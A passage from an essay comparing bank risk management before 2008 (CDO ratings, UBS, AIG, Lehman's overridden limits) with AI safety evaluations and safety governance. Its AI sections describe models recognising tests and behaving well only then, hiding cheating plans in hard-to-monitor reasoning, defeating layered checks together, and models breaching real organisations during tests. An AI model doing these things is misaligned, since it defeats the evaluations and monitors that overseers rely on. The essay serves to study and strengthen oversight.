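|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top slice of an ordinary pool | AAA | AAA | A | BBB | A |
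| Middle slice of the second-layer CDO | AAA | BBB | Too low to rate | Too low to rate | B |
| Top slice of the second-layer CDO | AAA | AAA | AAA | B | AAA |

If an analyst estimates a bond's default rate at 5 percent when it is really 7.5 percent, the bond's rating should be only slightly lower than the estimate implies. The same mistake would give the middle slice of the second-layer CDO the best possible rating when it should be rated near the bottom of investment grade. At a default rate of 10 percent, that slice loses half its expected value.

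The top slice of an ordinary pool held up much better. Its rating fell, but doubling the default rate reduced its expected value by only 0.01 percent. Securitisation alone was therefore not the main problem. The CDOs that ruined the banks were mostly second-layer CDOs, built from slices of mortgage pools. The simulation probably understates the risk of even their top slices, because it treats the pools as independent. In reality, different pools often contained loans from the same regions and years, and a national fall in house prices would hurt them all.

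In March 2007, when house prices were already falling, an investment firm called First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what its mortgage ratings depended on. Fitch's staff said its model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a few percent a year, as they had for 50 years. They said the model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for a long time. In that case, the damage might reach AA or AAA securities.

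Later that year the rating agency Moody's downgraded 14 percent of the tranches it had originally rated AAA in CDOs built from mortgages and other consumer debt. Of 30 AAA CDO tranches that Merrill Lynch had sold in 2007, 27 fell to junk, which means below investment grade.

### How $50 billion dropped out of UBS's risk reports

By the middle of 2007, UBS held $50 billion of super-senior tranches. They became its largest source of losses, and within a year it had written down about $21.7 billion on them. UBS described its mistakes in a 2008 report to shareholders, and its regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, confirmed that account after its own investigation. The commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) explains how senior managers could miss such a large holding.

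UBS relied too heavily on the tranches' AAA ratings and did not account for how much more suddenly a CDO's top tranche can lose value than an AAA company or government bond. It then hedged many of the tranches by buying protection against losses, but some of this protection covered only losses of up to 2 to 4 percent of a tranche's value. On a $1 billion tranche, a 2 percent hedge pays for the first $20 million of losses and leaves the bank exposed to the other $980 million. But the figures given to senior managers left out hedged positions, so they counted the exposure on the whole $1 billion as zero.

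Staff considered the tranches "VaR neutral", meaning that buying more of them did not raise the bank's VaR, and so left them out of key risk reports. A cap on the total dollar amount would have limited the holding whatever the models showed, but most of the bank's business lines had no such cap.

UBS also bought protection on its CDOs from specialist bond insurers. It did not account for how a fall in the CDOs' value would weaken those insurers, making the protection least reliable when the bank most needed it.

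A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a particular disaster, however unlikely, so it should catch what VaR misses. UBS ran stress tests, but it based them on historical data and discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic. The CDO traders were also sure they could sell the whole $50 billion at short notice.

UBS came close to discovering the problem in 2007, after Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund it had set up, lost money on mortgage securities. Internal auditors told a risk committee how quickly the top tranches of a CDO could lose their protection. The committee ordered a check on whether the investment bank had similar holdings, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. Meanwhile, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, the teams dealing in CDOs and mortgage securities were asking for higher risk limits, although the bank's analysts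 were warning about subprime loans. The commission notes that even those analysts did not expect AAA securities to lose value.

In 2008 UBS removed its American mortgage holdings from its daily VaR. According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the bank accepted that VaR did not properly capture the risk of hard-to-sell holdings and was not "an appropriate risk control tool" for them.

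### What AIG meant by a loss

AIG's *Q2 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007) shows that on 9 August 2007 the company's chief risk officer, Robert Lewis, told investors that its exposure to mortgages was well understood. He said that AIG's AAA and AA investments would be safe unless house prices fell to "depression proportions" and borrowers defaulted at rates never seen before. On the same call, Joseph Cassano made his remark about not losing a dollar on insured CDOs.

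Lewis and Cassano were both thinking about losses from borrowers failing to pay their mortgages. Lewis said that recent falls in the prices of mortgage securities were temporary and that AIG's financial strength meant it would never have to sell in a chaotic market. But AIG's insurance contracts required it to hand over cash as security when the insured tranches fell in value, even if they had not yet missed a payment. The company ran out of cash in September 2008. Even a perfect forecast of mortgage defaults would not have shown how much cash AIG would need when prices fell.

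In December 2007, Cassano told investors that the insured tranches had lost an estimated $1.5 billion in value. The *AIG Statement Summary* (2010), a document from the official inquiry into the crisis, shows that one of the calculations behind this estimate included two adjustments, of $3.6 billion and $732 million, that made the loss look smaller. Together, the adjustments were almost three times the loss Cassano reported. The US government eventually committed up to $182 billion to AIG.

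### Whether the models misled bankers or gave them cover

In *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article, Salmon (2009) blamed much of the crisis on the Gaussian copula and wrote that people had largely ignored warnings about its limits. But people may keep using a model they no longer trust if its answer is convenient, so the bankers were not necessarily the victims of bad mathematics that his account implies.

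The mathematicians who built the banks' models mostly did not trust the Gaussian copula. *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) draws on 114 interviews, including eight with mathematicians before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion of the model. Four were critical, and one of them called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth defended it as convenient but accepted that it underestimated extreme events. Five people are a small sample, but they spoke before the crash, so hindsight did not shape their answers.

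One of their complaints was that the model was inconsistent. A pool should have one correlation, and using that number should reproduce the prices of all the pool's slices. In practice, traders always had to use a higher correlation for the top slice than for the middle ones, and they took this as a sign that the model was wrong.

They kept using the model anyway, for reasons that MacKenzie and Spears found had little to do with accuracy. It gave different firms a common language for discussing prices. A trader whose model differed from the risk controllers' might look reckless to them and be unable to trade. Bonuses mattered even more. On the day a trader made a deal, the bank could credit him with the profit it expected over the deal's whole life. If his model differed too much from the accountants', he could lose that credit.

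The Gaussian copula thus served partly as cover for the traders, but the senior managers at UBS seem to have been misled. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone at the bank had deliberately taken on incalculable risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. The senior managers trusted the bank's risk controls, and the traders were still adding super-senior tranches in the spring of 2007.

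But people who trust a flawed model can still share responsibility for it. UBS's managers did not challenge stress tests that left out the harshest scenarios. Those scenarios seemed unrealistic because almost everyone at the bank expected house prices to hold up, and the test results then seemed to confirm that expectation. The securitisation staff who were buying second homes probably reasoned similarly. Understanding how the loans in a pool might default together was largely their job, as Cheng and colleagues point out.

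A chief executive who saw only a VaR figure could not tell which assumptions it depended on. Mathematicians in the same bank knew the model was poor, and some analysts there knew the loans were bad, but the chief executive got the figure without their doubts. Some people did question the models directly, and their banks often treated them badly.

### What AI safety evaluations can miss

The closest thing AI developers have to a VaR for catastrophe is the safety evaluation, a test of whether a model can or will do something dangerous, such as helping to make a weapon or deceiving the people who run it. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model.

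Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, warns against treating AI evaluations like the checks banks run on their financial models. His essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) compares the two to baseball and golf, which both involve hitting a ball with a stick but require different skills. Hsu is writing about banks that use AI, not companies that build it. But he also describes how banks and regulators gave the same AAA label to very different risks because they seemed close enough, and saying that an AI model "passed" could leave out just as much about the model.

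An evaluation can miss rare events, just as two years of trading data can. Suppose an AI model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 tasks. There is about a 90 percent chance that a thousand test runs will show no problem. If customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will do the dangerous thing about a thousand times daily.

More tests may not reduce this problem, because a model may behave differently in tests than in use. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside researchers reported that AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests and still be dangerous. AI evaluators have a harder job in this respect than rating agencies did, because loans do not perform better when an agency examines them.

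The people who put CDOs together knew how the rating agencies tested them. Fitch published its CDO model as a spreadsheet, so a bank could adjust a deal until it just passed. AI developers can do something similar without meaning to. If they keep changing a model until it passes a set of tests, they may end up with one that has learned to pass those tests but isn't safe.

Some tests can also measure only up to a certain level. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, judged by how long a skilled person would take. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it says that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. One model had already reached at least that level. An evaluator using these tasks can tell that such a model has passed 16 hours but not by how much.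 This resembles VaR, which marks where the worst losses begin but not how large they are, except that METR openly states the limit.

Evaluations can also cause harm. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during incorrectly set up evaluations. The incidents dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them at the end of July. They resemble the weak hedges at UBS because in both cases people relied on a safeguard that failed.

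Developers can also look for danger by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model planning to cheat on a task will sometimes write down the plan. But OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model became harder to monitor. When reasoning is hard to follow, finding nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Whether the banks' mistakes carry over

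The banks made two mistakes that AI developers could repeat. They took a lack of bad results as evidence of safety, and they assumed that failures would be independent.

The conditions for the first mistake clearly exist at AI developers. Their tests cover a small and unrepresentative sample of what a model will do in use, and some cannot detect the most serious results. It is less clear that developers draw the wrong conclusion from the results. In system cards, they often warn that tests may have missed something or that the model may have recognised that it was being tested. UBS's internal reports contained no such warnings, and its managers received consistently optimistic accounts until mid-2007.

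The second mistake can arise whenever a developer relies on several layers of protection. If three checks each miss 10 percent of dangerous models and fail independently, only 1 dangerous model in 1,000 will pass all three. Now suppose that 5 percent of dangerous models recognise tests and pass every check, while each check misses about 5 percent of the rest. Each check still misses about 10 percent overall, but about 1 dangerous model in 20 now passes all three, 50 times as many as before.

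The bad year in the loan example has the same effect, because a single cause defeats protections that looked separate. An AI model's ability to recognise tests might be such a cause, and so might unreadable reasoning if several checks depend on reading it. No one has shown that AI developers routinely multiply failure rates as if they were independent, as banks' models effectively did with mortgage pools. But developers who argue that a model is safe because it has many layers of protection should say what could defeat all the layers at once.

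The banks had an advantage over AI developers because they had data on defaults and house prices, which let Lehman's analysts estimate the losses in a meltdown so closely. AI developers have no such record of catastrophes and no accepted method for calculating their probability. Incidents like the break-ins are useful evidence about smaller failures, but they cannot show how likely a much larger one is.

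This also means AI developers cannot easily repeat the banks' most striking error. A bank could report that its holdings had almost no chance of a serious loss and support this with pages of calculations. When an AI leader puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent, the figure is clearly a personal judgment rather than a measurement.

### Whether open ignorance is safer than false precision

Banks would have been safer if rating agencies had admitted their uncertainty. Coval and his co-authors recommend that the agencies treat their own assumptions as uncertain. In their simulation, the middle slice of the second-layer CDO deserved an AAA rating if the bonds' default rate was 5 percent, but lost half its expected value if the rate was 10 percent. An analyst who thought there was just a 10 percent chance that the higher rate was correct should therefore have expected a loss of about 5 percent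 on the slice, which is far too much for an AAA rating. Without that valuable rating, banks could have created fewer of these securities.

An AI developer may lose nothing by admitting what it doesn't know, depending on what it does when its tests are inconclusive. If it releases a model unless the tests show danger, poor tests make release easier, even if the company carefully describes their limits. If it releases a model only when the tests can rule out a particular danger, poor tests delay the release, which gives the company a reason to improve them. Developers have sometimes followed this stricter rule for particular dangers.

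The history of the Gaussian copula shows that people can know a model's faults and still rely on it. The mathematicians who disliked it were open about its faults when researchers asked, and Fitch's staff told a caller exactly when their model would fail. The ratings and trades continued because bonuses, risk limits and capital rules all depended on the model's output and took no account of anyone's doubts about it.

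False precision also has one advantage, because other people can check it. Anyone who heard Viniar mention 25 standard deviations could work out that the model was wrong, and First Pacific Advisors found the weak point in Fitch's ratings with only a few questions. Someone who says only that a risk is real and that the tests have limits is much harder to prove wrong.

AI developers could make their evaluations easier to check without inventing a probability of catastrophe. They could train some models to secretly misbehave, give them to testers who don't know which models these are, and publish how many the testers catch. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally, so the result would probably overstate the testers' ability to find the natural kind. But if the testers missed 30 percent of the planted faults, it would be hard to treat a clean result as proof of safety.

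## How bank risk managers were overruled, moved or ignored

Large banks had a department, called the risk function, whose job was to stop the bank from taking too much risk. It usually worked under a chief risk officer. It set limits on how much the bank could hold or lose in each business, and measured how much of each limit the traders and lenders were using. When someone asked to exceed a limit, the risk function either made the decision or advised the executives who did. It also told the board of directors what risks the bank was taking and which limits it had broken.

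A risk manager's job is difficult even in a well-run bank. A trader can justify a deal by the profit he expects, but a risk manager who objects can point only to a loss that may never happen. She looks timid if the bank makes the deal and it works, and if the bank turns it down, nobody may ever find out whether she was right. Her influence therefore depends heavily on her rank, whom she reports to, and whether senior executives treat risk limits as binding.

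### How Lehman treated its limits

Lehman Brothers is the best-documented case. After it went bankrupt, the court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why, and his team reviewed about 34 million pages of documents. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) is based largely on what Lehman's staff wrote at the time, which makes it more reliable than memoirs or interviews alone.

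Lehman had mostly bought loans and property to sell them on, which its staff called the "moving" business. In 2006 its leaders decided to expand the "storage" business, in which the firm kept commercial property, leveraged loans and stakes in companies as its own investments. These were harder to sell in a downturn. The executive David Goldfarb oversaw both risk and the investment of the firm's own money, so he was responsible for both expanding these investments and restraining them. In March 2006 he presented a plan for revenue to grow by 13 percent a year and the firm's "risk appetite" by 15 percent.

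Lehman called its main risk limit its "risk appetite". This was the amount the firm could lose and still make a minimum profit, and staff compared it with the firm's actual risk every day. Lehman told its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), that this limit "could not be exceeded under any circumstances", as Valukas recounted to Congress in *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (2010). But Lehman raised the limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4.0 billion. This 74 percent increase was about five times the increase Goldfarb had planned.

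Suppose a bank's staff calculate that it is running $3.5 billion of risk, which is 52 percent over its limit of $2.3 billion. If the executives raise the limit to $4 billion, the bank is 12.5 percent under it, and the warning disappears from the daily report even though the bank still owns the same assets.

The largest single deal was Archstone, an owner of apartment buildings. In May 2007 Lehman agreed to help buy it, and its commitment included $2.3 billion for an ownership stake that it hoped to resell quickly. The deal was clearly going to take the firm over its risk limit, but Lehman left the stake out of its risk calculation from May to August. Once it included the stake, the firm was over the limit for several more months, and management responded by raising the limit again. Lehman later wrote off hundreds of millions of dollars on Archstone.

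Lehman treated its narrower limits the same way. One capped the size of any single deal, but in late 2006 management decided to stop enforcing it because it had lost the firm profitable business. By July 2007 Lehman had committed to about 30 deals over the cap. It also exceeded its limits on commercial property by 70 percent and on leveraged loans by 100 percent. That summer, some executives feared that Lehman could not find the cash for all its commitments. One of them, Ian Lowitt, wrote that "this is why one has concentration limits and overall portfolio limits".

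Lehman ran stress tests every month and periodically reported the results to the SEC and the board. The tests left out commercial property, private equity and, for a time, leveraged loans it had promised to make, which were among the firm's riskiest holdings. The tests the SEC saw showed losses of less than $4 billion in every scenario. In 2008 staff ran experimental tests that included these assets, and the losses rose to $9.4 billion in one scenario and $13.4 billion in another.

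Valukas told Congress that Lehman's models had calculated its risk accurately and had correctly shown that it was over its limits. Apart from the stress tests, the risk department produced the right information, and management chose not to act on it. At UBS, by contrast, senior managers could not see a $50 billion holding in the risk figures.

### What happened to Lehman's chief risk officer

Madelyn Antoncic was Lehman's chief risk officer for most of this period. Valukas cites press reports that the firm removed her in 2007, along with Michael Gelband, the head of its bond business, because they opposed the build-up of risky investments. Christopher O'Meara, until then the chief financial officer, took over as head of risk. According to popular accounts, executives also asked Antoncic to leave the room when they discussed deals, but those accounts are weaker evidence than the firm's own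 records.

Antoncic's role was also more complicated than the popular story suggests, because she reassured the regulator, whatever objections she was raising inside the firm. According to the SEC's notes of a meeting in July 2007, one of her colleagues explained that VaR was only a warning sign and that the risk appetite limit was the true, hard limit. Antoncic then came in and "gave virtually the same speech". At the time, Lehman was leaving Archstone out of its risk appetite calculation.

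Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, soon had similar worries and tried to limit Lehman's lending to risky companies. This is some evidence that Gelband's concerns did not come from unusual personal caution.

Shortly before the bankruptcy, several employees described how weak the risk function had been. Vincent DiMassimo wrote on 1 September 2008 that the function "lacked sufficient authority within the Firm" and that the business side dominated decisions. Nine days later Kentaro Umezaki wrote of a history of "end arounds", meaning that people had avoided risk decisions they disliked. Records of risk limits being broken and raised support these accounts, although staff at a collapsing firm have a motive to say that nobody listened to them.

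Valukas nevertheless found no grounds for suing Lehman's officers or directors over the risks they took. A company's risk limits are not law, and American courts rarely punish executives for business decisions they honestly expected to be profitable. Lehman's leaders had gained on rivals in earlier downturns by expanding while the rivals cut back, and they expected to do so again.

The SEC and Lehman's board could also have enforced the firm's risk limits, but did not. In October 2007 the SEC learned that Lehman was more than 20 percent over its newly raised limit, and asked only whether staff had reported this to the right people inside the firm. Management told the board more than once that the firm was taking more risk and had exceeded its limit, but left out some details, including what the stress tests excluded. Directors later told Valukas that they would have liked to know more about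 such problems if they were serious and lasting, but would not necessarily have acted. Having risk managers report directly to this board might therefore have changed little.

### Warnings at HBOS and Citigroup

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS. In written evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2009, he said he had told the bank that it was going too fast and that its culture discouraged challenge. The chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in late 2004. HBOS then made Jo Dawson, whose background was in sales, group risk director.

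HBOS asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate Moore's claims. KPMG rejected them in 2005, and the regulator, the Financial Services Authority, accepted KPMG's conclusions. Moore objected that KPMG, as HBOS's auditor, had a valuable client to keep. Crosby, who denied the allegations, had meanwhile become deputy chairman of the regulator. He resigned from that post the day after Moore's evidence became public.

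In its 2013 report on the failure of HBOS, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards called the bank's risk function "a cardinal area of weakness". It found that successive risk directors lacked experience in risk and knew that their next promotion would probably be to another part of the bank. The lending divisions had more power than the central risk staff who were supposed to check them.

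This supports what Moore said about the weakness of the risk function, but it doesn't show that he foresaw what ruined the bank. His team had looked mainly at the pressure on Halifax's branch staff to sell. The largest losses, about £25 billion, came from lending to companies, much of it on commercial property, and HBOS made many of the worst loans after he had left. If HBOS had listened to him in 2004, it might have kept a stronger risk function, and its risk managers might have noticed the bad corporate lending.

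At Citigroup, Richard Bowen was responsible for checking the quality of mortgages the bank bought from other lenders. He told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that in mid-2006 he found about 60 percent of the loans in one large programme to be defective, and that the share rose above 80 percent in 2007. A loan was defective if it broke Citigroup's lending policy or lacked documents the policy required. Citigroup sold most of these loans to investors such as Fannie Mae and promised that they met the required standard, so the investors could make it buy back any that did not.

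Bowen said that he warned his managers in emails, weekly reports and committee presentations, and that nothing changed. On 3 November 2007, the day before Charles Prince resigned as chief executive, he sent an email with a subject line beginning "URGENT" to four of Citigroup's most senior people, including its chief risk officer and Robert Rubin, a former US Treasury secretary who chaired the board's executive committee. Bowen told the commission that he had gone from supervising 220 people to supervising two, and that the bank cut his bonus. Rubin testified that the bank had acted on the email promptly, and Citigroup said that it had investigated and changed its review system.

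Bowen also said that in a separate programme for buying subprime loans, the unit's own chief risk officer, who was nominally independent, changed many of the underwriters' decisions from "turn down" to "approved".

Bowen warned about Citigroup's promises on the paperwork for mortgages it had sold, but most of the bank's write-downs in late 2007 came from CDO tranches held by its investment bank. Moore, too, had warned about something other than his bank's largest loss. Both cases are better evidence of how banks treated people who brought bad news than of whether those people could have prevented the disaster.

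### A bank that acted on small losses

Risk management worked better at Goldman Sachs. In December 2006 its mortgage traders lost money on ten trading days in a row. The sums were small, but David Viniar, the chief financial officer, later told *The New York Times* that the losses no longer matched what the bank's models predicted. He called a meeting of traders and risk managers, who reviewed the bank's mortgage positions and decided to reduce its exposure. Viniar wrote the next day that Goldman should be "aggressive distributing things". During 2007 the bank went further and made money by betting that mortgage securities would fall in value.

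Goldman did not need an accurate forecast of house prices to do this. It required traders to value their holdings at current market prices every day, had staff outside the trading desks check those values, and treated a run of small losses as a reason to look more closely.

These controls protected Goldman but not its customers. "Distributing things" meant selling mortgage securities to other investors, some of whom lost heavily. In 2010 Goldman paid $550 million to settle an SEC case over a CDO that Fabrice Tourre helped put together. When a firm can sell a risk, good risk management may only transfer it to someone else.

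In March 2008, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the UK and the United States issued a report comparing large financial firms. According to Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, the supervisors concluded that the firms that did well had strong, independent risk functions and senior managers who regularly discussed risk with the business units. Some of these firms had begun to reduce their exposure in 2006, when mortgage securities were still fairly easy to sell and cheap to insure. Firms that did badly relied too much on credit ratings and historical data.

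The supervisors wrote this after they knew which firms had lost money. If house prices had recovered, Goldman's meeting after ten days of losses might now look like an overreaction. A more convincing test would measure the strength of each bank's risk function before the crisis and then see which banks did better.

### An index of risk functions

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) carried out such a test in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*. The final version of the study covers the 72 exchange-listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies (companies that own banks) at the end of 2007. These 72 held 78 percent of the American banking system's assets.

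The researchers read the companies' public filings for 1994 to 2009 and collected six facts about each company's risk function in each year. The table gives the average for each fact, treating each company in each year as a separate observation.

| Part of the index | Average |
|---|---|
| Company has a chief risk officer or equivalent | 80.6% |
| That officer is one of the company's executives | 40.2% |
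| That officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Officer's pay, without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| At least one independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance | 30.7% |
| The risk committee met more often than average that year | 43.9% |

They combined the six measures into a Risk Management Index. They did not have to judge which measures mattered most, because they used a standard statistical method that gives the most weight to those that tend to rise and fall together. Companies disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives, so the researchers often had to estimate the risk officer's pay. They assumed it was just below the fifth-highest executive's, which probably made some weak risk officers look stronger than they were.

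In 1994, 40 percent of the banks had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, so having one no longer distinguished one bank from another. The officers' rank and pay varied much more. In nearly 70 percent of cases, no independent director on the committee overseeing risk had any background in finance.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured tail risk as the average fall in a company's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. The typical fall was 4.7 percent. They compared companies' tail risk in 2007 and 2008 with their average index score in 2005 and 2006, allowing for differences such as size, profitability and the types of loans they made.

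Companies with stronger risk functions did better in the crisis. A score for risk function strength that was one standard deviation higher went with 10.6 percent lower tail risk. These companies also had fewer bad loans, higher share returns and higher profits relative to their assets. Profits were 89 percent higher relative to the average, but banks were earning little in those years, so a small difference looks large as a percentage. The researchers advise caution about all these figures because the comparison cannot account for every difference between companies.

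Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, a score one standard deviation higher in one year went with tail risk 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower in the next. The effect is modest, and a risk function stronger by this amount would not make a reckless bank safe. If a bank's shares would otherwise fall by 4.7 percent on its worst days, they would fall by 4.1 to 4.4 percent instead.

The study also doesn't establish which feature of the risk function accounted for its results. In the crisis years, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better oversight by the board's risk committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid risk officer. When the researchers compared each company only with itself in other years, neither feature on its own was clearly linked to tail risk, although the full index was. The study therefore gives only weak support to the idea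 that a bank can make itself safe by giving one person a senior title and a high salary.

The study also does not show that these risk functions kept their banks out of mortgage securities. The July 2010 draft reported that banks with higher scores had held fewer of the riskier mortgage securities. In the 2012 version, that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks' disproportionate share of those securities.

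Companies with higher scores gave shareholders better returns in 2007 and 2008. In normal years higher scores were not linked to better returns, although these companies were somewhat more profitable relative to their assets. This helps to explain why banks let their risk functions stay weak. A chief executive who strengthened the risk function in 2004 could not expect to see a benefit in the share price until a crisis came.

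### Whether strong risk functions made banks safer

One objection is that cautious banks take fewer risks and also appoint powerful risk officers. If so, powerful risk officers are a result of caution, and appointing one at a reckless bank would achieve little.

Some of the evidence in Ellul and Yerramilli's study supports this objection. In 1998 Russia defaulted on part of its debt, and many banks lost money in the turmoil that followed. The risk-function scores of the banks that suffered most stayed lower than other banks' from 1999 to 2009 and rose no faster. If banks chose their risk functions by learning from experience, these banks should have strengthened theirs most. The evidence suggests instead that a bank has a fairly fixed attitude to risk, and that a weak risk function is part of it.

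The opposite bias is also possible. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk team to manage them. Strong risk functions would then look less useful than they are, because the banks that had them would be the ones that needed them most. Larger banks and those that traded more derivatives did have higher scores.

To test whether culture explained the result, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. A bank's tail risk was lower in the years after its score rose. A permanently cautious culture can't explain that, because it would be the same every year, but a change in attitude could. A new board might decide to cut risk and also promote the risk officer, and the promotion itself might have had no effect.

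They therefore looked for something that would push a bank to strengthen its risk function without reflecting its own attitude to risk. They used the changes that other banks of similar size had made to theirs between 1998 and 2000. Banks tend to copy their peers, so these changes helped predict a bank's own score in later years. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk. The method works only if the peers' changes had no other connection with the bank's later risk. That is uncertain, because a 1999 law let banks expand into new businesses, and banks of similar size may have responded to it in similar ways.

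In a January 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli had tried another approach, treating risk and the risk function as influences on each other. The link weakened but did not disappear. In the final version, they say that both explanations probably play a part and are very difficult to separate. The safest conclusion is that a strong risk function probably reduces risk a little by itself and is also a useful sign of a cautious bank. An outsider deciding how far to trust a bank can use that sign without knowing the cause, but a regulator's order that every bank appoint a strong risk officer would reduce risk only if the effect is causal.

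### Whom the risk officer reports to

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive depends for her job on the person whose plans she may need to oppose. If she reports to the board, she can take her objections there. At Lehman in 2006 and 2007, the risk function reported instead to the head of a business line, although the SEC's rules required it to be independent.

The final Risk Management Index does not include reporting lines, which Aebi, Sabato and Schmid studied in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012). They found that American banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and returns on equity in the crisis than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly either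 unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

That last finding fits the evidence that chief executives' shareholdings did not make banks safer either. A risk officer who reports to the board is useful because she gives directors information that the chief executive might prefer to leave out. However, cautious boards may be the ones that ask for this arrangement, so the study has the same problem of cause and effect as the index.

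### Whether the risk managers saw the danger

Many risk managers knew no better than the executives. UBS's risk controllers seem to have missed the danger, and AIG's chief risk officer, Robert Lewis, was among those reassuring its investors. Giving such risk managers more power would not have reduced their companies' holdings.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. A risk manager who objected and lost his job may later testify to Parliament or Congress, while one who approved everything has little reason to talk about it. We rarely hear about risk managers who objected to deals that turned out well. Someone who opposed every mortgage purchase from 2003 onwards would have looked wrong for about four years, and executives might have stopped listening to her for reasons that seemed sensible.

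In *Risk Management Failures* (2008), the economist René Stulz argues that a large loss does not prove that risk management failed. Suppose a bank's risk managers correctly report that a trade has a 1 percent chance of losing $500 million, and the board decides that the likely profit is worth the risk. If the bank then loses the money, the risk managers have still done their job, because the executives and the board are responsible for deciding how much known risk to take.

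In Stulz's view, risk management fails when staff miss a risk, measure it incorrectly, fail to tell the bank's leaders about it, or fail to monitor and manage it properly. UBS did not measure its super-senior holdings correctly. Lehman's stress tests were incomplete, so its board lacked important information. But Lehman's leaders knew they were exceeding their limits and decided to carry on, which by Stulz's definition was mostly bad judgement rather than bad risk management.

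When risk managers measure badly or share everyone's optimism, a bank needs better methods and people with a different outlook. UBS mainly needed these. A bank whose executives ignore good risk measurements needs to give its risk managers more authority, and this was Lehman's main need. Nobody has counted how many of the other banks that failed were like UBS and how many were like Lehman.

### Signs that a firm has sidelined its risk function

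The cases and studies suggest several signs that an outsider or a director could check, though some require access to internal records. One sign alone proves little, since a growing bank sometimes has a good reason to raise a risk limit.

- The firm raises a limit soon after exceeding it and does not reduce the risk.
- Exceptions become routine, as with the 30 or so Lehman deals that were over the cap on single transactions.
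- Reports to the board or the regulator leave out the largest positions, or those that would be hardest to sell.
- The head of risk reports to someone who is responsible for growth, or cannot speak to the board without the chief executive's permission.
- The head of risk ranks well below the people who run the businesses and earns much less than they do.
- The head of risk leaves or changes jobs after a dispute, and the successor has no experience in risk.
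- Employees who report problems afterwards lose staff, pay or responsibilities.
- When someone complains that the risk function is too weak, the firm gives the investigation to a company that depends on it for other work.
- The board's risk committee seldom meets, or none of its independent members understands the business.
- Nobody can name a profitable-looking deal that the firm cancelled or made smaller because the risk function objected.

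## How much power safety staff have at AI developers, compared with bank risk managers

The safety function at frontier AI developers includes the researchers who test models, the committees that review the results, and the officers and directors who can delay a release. Most of the signs that a bank has sidelined its risk managers would also be signs of a sidelined safety function at an AI developer, but outsiders have less evidence to check for them. Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, could read what the bank's staff wrote to each other, while outsiders know AI developers mostly through published policies, resignations and disputes that reach the press. They can learn more from these sources about who has formal authority than about who uses it.

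### Who decides on training and release

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a staff group called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, accepts or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

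OpenAI's safety committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when the company restructured after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI agreed that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it. The committee's chair at the time, Zico Kolter, was a professor of machine learning, whereas most bank risk committees before the 2008 crisis had no independent director with a background in finance. But the committee is not publicly known to have halted any release that the chief executive wanted.

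OpenAI has since added more checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear how often the group sees them.

Safety staff have more direct power over experiments. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every OpenAI research job in which a model carries out a task by itself now needs an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. If a monitoring system detects a problem, it can trigger a central service called Control Room to stop the job, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job stops. Lehman's executives could carry on after reading that they were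 over a limit, whereas an OpenAI researcher would have to get round the software to do the same. Whoever approves the safety cases could still approve weak ones.

Anthropic's safety policy in force in 2025 gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company follows the policy. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, was given that job in October 2024. A founder would be much harder for executives to ignore or dismiss than a typical bank risk officer. However, Kaplan was also helping to lead the research that the policy was meant to restrain. Lehman's David Goldfarb had a similar conflict when he oversaw both the firm's risk and the investments it was expanding.

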